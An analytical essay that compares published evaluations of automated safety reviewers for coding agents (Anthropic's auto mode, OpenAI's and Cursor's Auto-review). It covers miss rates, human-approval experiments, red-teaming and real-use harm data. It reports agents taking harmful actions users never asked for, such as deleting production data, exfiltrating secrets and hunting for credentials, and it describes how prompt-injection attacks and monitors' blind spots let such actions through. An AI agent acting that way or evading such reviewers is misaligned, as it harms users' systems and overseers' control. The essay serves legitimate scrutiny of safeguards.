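OpenAI has released comparable figures for Auto-review in Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent judges its requests to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested Auto-review on requests from OpenAI's internal traffic that users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them and refused 0.9%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because people also approve dangerous requests.

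The vendor also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% over all actions. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer judges the other 720 and refuses 7, which is about 1% of the actions it judged but only 0.07% of all actions. The 99.93% rate therefore reflects how much work fits inside the sandbox more than it reflects the reviewer's judgment.

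For dangerous actions, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, saying that internal traffic contained too few real ones. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Its miss rate on prompt injection was 0.7%, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack: running the attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. According to a footnote, the miss rate is 9.8% when the test includes the other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering.

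The vendor says Auto-review let most of these cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be true, but it would mean the test set had the wrong labels. A vendor can lower almost any miss rate if it reconsiders labels only after seeing which cases it missed. A team that is mainly worried about deleted data should start from the 9.8%.

The vendor also reports that Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench. A run counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any of its actions, even if the rejection came after the damage was done.

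The most serious gap is that the post gives no sample sizes. One miss in 150 cases and 100 misses in 15,000 both round to 0.7%, but the first is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4%. The post does disclose that both human and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and it warns against treating the mode as a guarantee of security.

Cursor has disclosed much more about its method than about its results. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how the company tested its Auto-review feature. The team started with about 12 hours of internal developer sessions and removed duplicates of common actions, leaving 6,122 labelled rows. They then added synthetic cases in which an agent might read secrets, touch production data or follow untrusted instructions. Whenever they changed the policy on what to block, they updated the test set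 to match. They also ran cases repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they took that as a sign of unclear instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a check in its post.

Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate or false-block rate. They report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how often the classifier is right. Cursor states in its *Run Modes* documentation that Auto-review is not a security boundary and can wrongly allow or wrongly block actions.

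| | Anthropic | Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | Gomes and McPeak (Cursor) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 | Not published | Not published |
| Synthetic dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 | 9.7% (overeager); 0.7% or 9.8% (prompt injection); sizes not given | Not published |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.9% of user-approved requests; size not given | Not published |

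The data in the table do not support ranking OpenAI's 9.7% ahead of Anthropic's 17%. OpenAI's figure lies inside the 9% to 30% interval around Anthropic's, and it comes from synthetic cases, which may be easier. Anthropic's classifier missed real cases at three times the rate of synthetic ones, though the two sets covered different kinds of harm. A fair comparison would run both products on the same actions with the same labels.

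Outsiders can run some of these tests themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation links to the full public text of the reviewer's policy, and Claude Code prints its default rules on request. A team could choose fifty commands that would do real damage on its own systems, write a plausible user request for each, then run them on a disposable copy of those systems and count how many the classifier allows. With so few cases the result would be as uncertain as Anthropic's, but it would reflect dangers to the team's own systems.

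## Experiments that compare the safeguard with human approval

Whether auto mode reduces risk "for most users" depends on how many dangerous actions it misses and how many the users themselves would have stopped. A miss rate on labelled actions measures only the first. Measuring the second requires showing people dangerous commands and counting how many they refuse. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, and it is the most direct evidence for the new wording of the company's claim.

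### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it with auto mode's verdict on the same command.

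The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%, 95% Wilson interval 11.6% to 15.8%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%, interval 87.0% to 90.7%). The intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, about an eighth of the 910 that the testers let through.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The 13.6% average therefore depends on when in the session the experimenters made the swap, and a developer who answers a hundred prompts in a sitting probably blocks closer to 5%.

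Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop than it seems to.

### Where both checks fail

Anthropic reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 of the commands and that the tester alone blocked 6. The other cells follow by subtraction.

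| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the safeguard and a person, the two together would have stopped 943, raising detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would also have had to answer all the prompts again.

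The gain is even smaller than the testers' low catch rate would suggest. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught only 6 (5%). A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, provided the testers did not all see the same few commands. So the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Anthropic does not list the commands, so we can only guess why, but people and auto mode could both easily miss a command that looks like routine maintenance.

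The order of the checks matters much more. If auto mode sent everything it flagged to these same testers, who could then release it, only the 137 commands that both had blocked would stay blocked, and detection would fall to 13.0%.

An independent experiment came close to testing this arrangement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. In one version, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven, and people approved 46% of them. People who decided on every action themselves approved 40% of the seven, a difference that could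 be due to chance.

Yan's prompts described each action neutrally and gave no warning that a model had flagged it. With a warning, people might have rejected more of the dangerous actions. But a safeguard that detects every dangerous action can still stop only half of them if a person makes the final decision.

Claude Code mostly avoids this problem because it reports blocks to the agent. But after three blocks in a row it falls back on manual approval, so the requests the agent pursues most persistently go to the check that did worse in Anthropic's own experiment.

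### Approval fatigue

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%, although Anthropic does not say whether it counted rejections the same way both times. Anthropic takes the high acceptance rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers are inattentive. Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is much better evidence, because every tester faced a command they should have refused.

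Users' settings also limit what manual approval can catch. By June, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. At some point, 62% had either switched off all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. The experiment favored manual approval in this respect, because its testers saw the dangerous command, while a person in a session with no prompts can't catch anything.

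Developers describe their own habits more favourably than Anthropic's test would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read requests carefully, the group would probably have caught more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Either people overrate their own care or the testers were less careful than developers usually are.

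The same drift appears over months in the review of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The study can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

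Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when the user isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

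### Limits of the August experiment

Anthropic's testers risked nothing of their own. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% therefore probably understates how often developers stop a dangerous command on their company's live systems. However, the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, which would make the figure too high. Nobody has measured either effect, but developers at work would have to stop dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

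The choice of commands probably favoured auto mode. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, mostly because it treated a vague request as consent. This weakness had less chance to show when a dangerous command appeared out of nowhere, because little in the conversation looked like consent. Subtler commands would presumably have fooled more people too, and the experiment can't show whether their performance or auto mode's would have dropped more.

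Anthropic also does not report a false-block rate for the experiment. Readers need that rate to interpret the 89%, because a check that refused every command would have scored 100%. The published rate (0.4%) comes from the March classifier and a different set of actions.

Anthropic paid for the study and was about to change a default based on the result. It helps that an outside vendor recorded the decisions, but Anthropic's post leaves out who chose the commands and whether the classifier's developers had already worked with similar ones. It is also vague about the participants, who are "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison reproduced. An outside group could repeat the experiment with its own commands and with developers whose experience it had checked.

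The day after Anthropic published the data, Simon Willison, who had criticised auto mode at its launch, accepted that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Willison also gave a new example of an attack through a software package. The package's test instructions begin by using a small helper tool to download model files, and the tool sends out all the data it can reach. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this. A person would probably approve the command too, since it looks like ordinary setup.

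He still prefers to limit what agents can reach. Anthropic's result isn't evidence against doing that, because the experiment compared two ways of approving a command and didn't change what the agent could reach.

### Careful reviewers and the March warning

The August result is consistent with Anthropic's March warning that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful approvers, because a classifier can catch more dangerous commands than someone who approves out of habit and still catch fewer than someone who reads each command. For example, a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands would go from missing 5% to missing 11% after switching to auto mode.

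The experiment can't show how many such reviewers there are, because each tester faced only one dangerous command. The average could be the same whether everyone catches about one in seven or 10% of people catch 95% and the rest catch about 4.5%. A careful minority is quite possible, but it's unlikely that a few perfect reviewers made all the catches, since they should have caught about 16 of auto mode's misses and the testers caught 6.

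For a whole team, though, if careful people catch 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else catches 5%, manual approval beats 89% only when careful people review more than 93% of the dangerous commands. Few teams could expect that across all their work, so "for most users" is probably right about clearly dangerous commands. A team could well reach that share on production systems if two careful engineers hold all the access. Those engineers would do even better to keep auto mode on and review what it allows. If they caught even half of the dangerous commands it missed, the combination would stop about 94.5%, whereas the testers in the experiment would have added only 0.6 points.

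The 95% is an assumption and may overstate how well people perform. None of these studies measured experienced engineers approving commands on systems they know well. The closest evidence is on the review of AI-written code, and it is not encouraging.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. One of these tasks was to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

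Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the study required, but the checks were often too general to reveal the problem, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The most proficient programmers fixed 57%, but there were only seven of them.

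These were subtle defects in small exercises, so the percentages don't transfer to dangerous commands. But a reviewer's confidence seems to be poor evidence that the review worked. Time spent was a better sign, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found weak evidence that an obvious failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are very small, but if the effect is real, a user who takes over after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row might check the next prompt closely and then become less careful again.

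A team also can't assume that developers who review generated code carefully will review an agent's actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes did report approving destructive commands without close review less often. These results are self-reported, so actual habits may be worse.

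People can do much better than 13.6% in the right conditions. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those that exceeded the request. They had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the request. The rate still varied widely by action. Participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time, perhaps because the call seemed helpful. There is therefore no single human catch rate to compare a safeguard with, and a vendor can largely determine the baseline by choosing the test conditions.

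### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do read some of what the agent shows them, even if they approve commands without much attention.

This may be because users review a plan once per task, rather than a command every few seconds, and the plan describes the work in terms of what they wanted. To judge a command, the user has to work out what it will do and whether that serves the task, usually while thinking about something else.

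Users can reject a plan without having spotted a danger, for example because they prefer a different design or forgot to mention a requirement. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. Anthropic did not insert dangerous steps into plans to test whether users would notice them, so there is no figure for plans comparable to the 13.6%.

One independent comparison suggests that reviewing plans helps, mostly by preventing problems early. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants used four forms of oversight to supervise agents that operate websites. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was under way.

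That fits the way overeager behaviour arises. For example, the agent that searched for other credentials did so after a login error, so a plan approved beforehand would not have mentioned the search. Approving the plan lets a person decide whether the agent should touch the production database at all, but catching a wrong command an hour later still requires a check on each command. Auto mode was far better than the testers at catching clearly dangerous commands.

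## Tests commissioned from outside evaluators

A developer tends to test for the dangers it already has in mind, and it has usually built the safeguard to stop those. Outside evaluators can bring attacks that the developer didn't write and keep some of them as a held-out set.

Anthropic reported two such tests in August 2026. The British AI safety start-up Apollo Research attacked auto mode itself. The security start-up Trajectory Labs tested whole agents, including OpenAI's, against prompt injection.

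### What the contract can take away

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims and to add expertise and an independent method. Independence is probably the hardest of these to secure, because the developer controls access to the product and has most of the bargaining power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who needs access to the next model also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer.

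Payment can also push evaluators to soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the firms they audited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that close relationships with a developer's staff can have the same effect, and that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the result.

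Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's conflict of interest but does not remove it. METR, which assesses risks from advanced models, takes no compensation for that work but relies on companies for access and free use of their models. Researchers with no vendor involvement avoid the conflict, but they can usually test only what any customer can reach.

The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio shows how a paid evaluator can stay independent. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses this funding and publishes its own report alongside the developer's. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not bad results. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to train for.

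Anthropic's two tests meet some of these standards. Both used attacks that Anthropic had not seen. But Anthropic doesn't disclose what it paid the evaluators or whether they could have published a bad result without its consent.

### Apollo Research's attacks on real sessions

Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether auto mode would block them. It used three datasets, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Because the sessions were real, the classifier had to pick out the dangerous action from ordinary requests and commands.

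Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes. Apollo tested the new version on the held-out attacks. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

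That 7% includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making its fixes, and Anthropic gives no separate rate for the held-out set. The other two figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the held-out set contained 1,000 attacks and auto mode at first missed 120 of them, the same 12%. Catching half of those removes 60 misses, and newly missing 2% of the 880 it had caught adds about 18. That leaves 78 misses, or 7.8%. If the miss rate on the held-out set started near 12%, the fixes worked almost as well on new attacks as on familiar ones.

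Some of this change could be noise, since the old classifier, run a second time, would probably have caught a few attacks it missed the first time. But noise alone would produce about as many new misses as new catches, and the example has 60 new catches and only 18 new misses. So most of the improvement is probably real, provided the set was large.

Neither company has published the number of attacks in the test. Seven misses in 100 attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate from 3% to 14%, while 70 misses in 1,000 would narrow the range to 6% to 9%. Anthropic also hasn't published the strengthened classifier's false-block rate, so catching more attacks may also have meant interrupting more legitimate use.

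Anthropic warns that 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate on real traffic could be higher than 7% because, as the March results suggested, an obviously malicious action can be easier to recognise than a well-meant one that goes too far.

Apollo Research published *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) on 13 July, more than three weeks before Anthropic's post. It is a short summary with no miss rates or sample sizes, but it does reveal that the pilot included more than inserted attacks. Apollo also ran existing benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, on which OpenAI has published a score for Auto-review, and a further "dynamic" test. Neither Apollo's post nor Anthropic's gives results for these. There may be an innocent reason, but the omission shows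 how much of an outside test can go unreported even when both the vendor and the evaluator write about it.

The report is more useful on why such a safeguard is difficult to build. For example, Apollo asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks some work that would never have done harm, while waiting leaves few chances to prevent harm. Auto mode mostly waits, since it doesn't check ordinary edits to project files. Apollo also asks what counts as user authorisation, an issue that was the main source of misses in March. The fixes Anthropic describes mostly concern what information the classifier receives and where data may go, so they may have helped less with authorisation.

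Apollo also has a commercial interest. It sells a monitoring product for AI agents and ends the report by inviting other developers to commission similar campaigns. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but a company seeking more such work would find it awkward to publish a damning first report.

### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as stolen data or financial fraud.

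The test covered three Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The approximate counts below are calculated from percentages Anthropic published.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 for each model | 720 for each model | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, all checks off | about 2 in total | 2,160, if these are the same three | 0.09% |
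| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 | 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 | 720 | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs compared the versions available on 17 July, so its results don't cover the newer Auto-review mentioned in Anthropic's footnote, which OpenAI released before the results came out.

Trajectory Labs does not appear to have published its own report. It describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a "stealth AI security startup working with leading AI companies" and gives little other detail there about its business. Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to disclose enough for readers to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. Anthropic's summary gives the versions and settings, but not enough information for anyone to repeat the test.

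### How high the true rate could be

No successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

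For 720 attempts the bound is 0.42%, or about one attack in 240.

But the attempts were not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If an agent ignores a hidden instruction once, it will probably ignore it the next nine times. In the extreme case where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the repeats add no information and the test amounts to 72 attempts. The bound then rises to 4.1%, or about one attack in 25.

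The truth presumably lies somewhere between. Statisticians describe the resemblance between repeated runs with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 72 scenarios and ten runs of each, the number of independent attempts that the test is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1+9\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.5, this gives about 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. ρ can't be estimated from the results, because every run with auto mode ended the same way.

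Another test suggests that successful attacks do cluster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker, made by the security firm Gray Swan, that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, about 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or roughly 45 of 8,000. If those 45 had been spread at random, they would have hit about 27 scenarios, but they hit only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much weaker than others, and an attacker who finds a weak one can go back to it.

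Running three Claude models on the same 72 scenarios doesn't fix this, because it adds no new scenarios. Clustering also makes OpenAI's result less certain. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't report how many scenarios produced them.

Even the 4.1% bound holds only for attacks that resemble the ones in the test, because it was calculated as if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent will meet. A real attacker looks for whatever works. Willison (2026) likewise said in June that 6,000 failed injection attempts gave no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach.

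### How much of this is due to auto mode

In this test, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with all checks off, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. With auto mode on, none succeeded. Even if auto mode made no difference, both successes would have occurred in the unprotected runs about one time in four. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but almost no evidence about what the classifier adds.

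The test provides stronger evidence for OpenAI's safeguard than for the other one. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, a reduction of 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to mislead without its safeguard, so there were more successful attacks to prevent. A customer choosing between the two products would still prefer the one with the lower final rate, but the OpenAI results are more informative about whether a classifier reduces risk.

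Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model because the test left out the browser protections in the companies' own extensions. But it presents the results under a heading that credits auto mode with reducing the risk of prompt injection.

To measure the safeguard separately, testers could give it the harmful action directly, as if the agent had already fallen for the attack. OpenAI did roughly this with its synthetic cases for Auto-review. Testers could also use attacks that often fool the model. In the Gray Swan test, Anthropic also switched on the injection probes that auto mode uses. At least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. For the older Opus 4.8, the number fell from 23 to 15. These results are for the probes, not for the classifier that approves actions.

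The published results from Apollo and Trajectory Labs compare auto mode with an earlier version of itself, with a competitor and with having no checks, but not with human reviewers. Anthropic lists third-party testing among the measures on which auto mode "matched or outperformed human approval", but these results can't support that claim. The experiment with paid testers does support a claim of that kind for clearly dangerous commands.

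### Attacks made for an older model

The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were developed on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. They were therefore new to every model in the comparison, and they were not tailored to OpenAI's product. If anything, one might expect them to work better on other Claude models.

Reusing attacks developed against an earlier model also made the test easier to pass. Somebody who develops an attack against one model keeps the wording that works, so the attack depends partly on that model's weaknesses. A newer model may have lost those weaknesses and gained others that nobody looked for. As Anthropic describes the test, the attackers also didn't adjust their attacks in response to auto mode. A determined attacker would change their approach after seeing the classifier block an attempt.

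In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic similarly warns that fixed attack sets can give "a false sense of security". The Gray Swan attacker also learned on earlier models, but it trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, and it had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in four scenarios even with the probes on. Anthropic fairly points out that this test is harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

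Results also vary widely between attack sets. GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access failed 19.03% of the time in the Trajectory Labs test. The same model failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and on a Gray Swan benchmark a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. These tests used different tasks and settings, so all three figures could be correct, but a buyer who saw only one could misjudge the model's failure rate by a factor of six.

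A single-attempt test score understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. The Trajectory Labs percentages count single attempts, so they are more like the one-attempt rates than the 15-attempt rates.

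Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher reported a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode on 26 August 2026, and that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because auto mode is a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee. The attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so the reported zero is still accurate. Crosley considers Anthropic's response honest but argues that the company should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

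## Data from real use

Finding out how often agents do harm in ordinary work requires examining real sessions, because tests with invented attacks can't show it. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 and published the result in its August post, under the heading "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions".

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic started with sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

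One scale measures how severe the harm was. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. The other measures how explicitly the user asked for the action.

Severity alone would not be enough to identify an incident, because a user may want a destructive command. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents deleted two tables from production databases. The developers had just created both as temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so the team lost nothing. A grader who looked only at the commands might have counted two serious incidents.

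At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, which makes it less likely that the company picked a flattering threshold. But if the levels were cumulative, so that "7 or above" includes "8 or above", the results share many of the same sessions and aren't separate confirmations.

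The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with paid testers, but smaller. An eightfold reduction, as in that experiment, would turn 6.3% into 0.8%, not 2.4%. Perhaps real harmful actions are harder to recognise than the experiment's clearly dangerous commands, or developers are more careful with their own systems. This is only a guess, because the two studies have different denominators.

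### Why the order could reverse

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic does not disclose how many sessions each mode had, how many the pipeline flagged, or what triggers a flag. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell which mode had more harmful sessions. The counts below are invented, and only the two percentages come from Anthropic.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
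| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| All sessions (invented) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful flagged sessions | about 6 | about 7 |

Auto mode has the lower percentage here but a slightly higher number of harmful sessions. This reversal happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one.

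Auto mode could plausibly have a higher flag rate because longer sessions contain more actions that could trigger a flag. If blocked attempts also trigger flags, the pipeline will include sessions in which the safeguard worked and no harm followed, and these will lower auto mode's percentage.

Harm in unflagged sessions doesn't appear in the figures. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* links safety review to enforcing the company's usage policy, which covers what users do with Claude. If the pipeline mainly looks for misuse, it could miss an agent that deletes the wrong table by mistake. Such accidents are common among reported failures. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild had no attacker.

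Without the counts, readers also can't calculate a margin of error. With 100 flagged sessions in each mode, the result would be roughly 6 harmful sessions against 2, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it would be 63 against 24, a difference almost certainly too large to be chance. Anthropic has enough users that the sample was probably large, but publishing the number of flagged sessions in each mode would remove the doubt.

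The opt-in rule probably skews the sample towards individuals. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, people on consumer plans control the use of their data with a setting, while the company doesn't train on commercial customers' code unless they choose to provide it. The sample may therefore include few engineers at companies with large production systems, although their sessions could do the most damage.

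### Who was using auto mode

Auto mode was optional in May and June, so the two groups differ in more than the safeguard. Before auto mode existed, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may also write clearer instructions and set up safer environments, which would make auto mode look better than it is.

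They may also give their agents harder tasks, which would make it look worse. In the same study, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures come from Anthropic's public API, so they don't show how Claude Code users divide their work between modes.

Production work is a more serious problem for the comparison. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends much the same. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause production-level harm, so they would contain more of that harm even if both checks were equally good. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest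 patients.

The change of default on 14 August allows a fairer comparison because it switched many users who had never picked a mode. Anthropic could compare those users' sessions in the weeks before and after the change. For a later group of customers, it could switch a randomly chosen half first.

### When a model grades the harm

Anthropic's choice of grader could also favour auto mode. In March, most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier read too much consent into what the user had said. A grader with the same tendency would score such actions as requested by the user, and the 2.4% would exclude them. It would exclude fewer of the harmful actions in manual sessions, because no classifier had filtered those sessions beforehand.

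Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large this effect is, because the company doesn't name the grading model or report any check of its grades against human judgment. It disclosed more in its autonomy study, which used Claude to classify agents' work. The researchers checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement in an action, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. They therefore treated its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. They also warned that Claude's classifications did not distinguish production work from evaluations, and a severity score of 7 can depend on that distinction.

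The study also gave sample sizes, including 998,481 individual actions, and confidence intervals for many of its results. Anthropic can evidently report field data in a form that others can assess.

### Prevented incidents and satisfied customers

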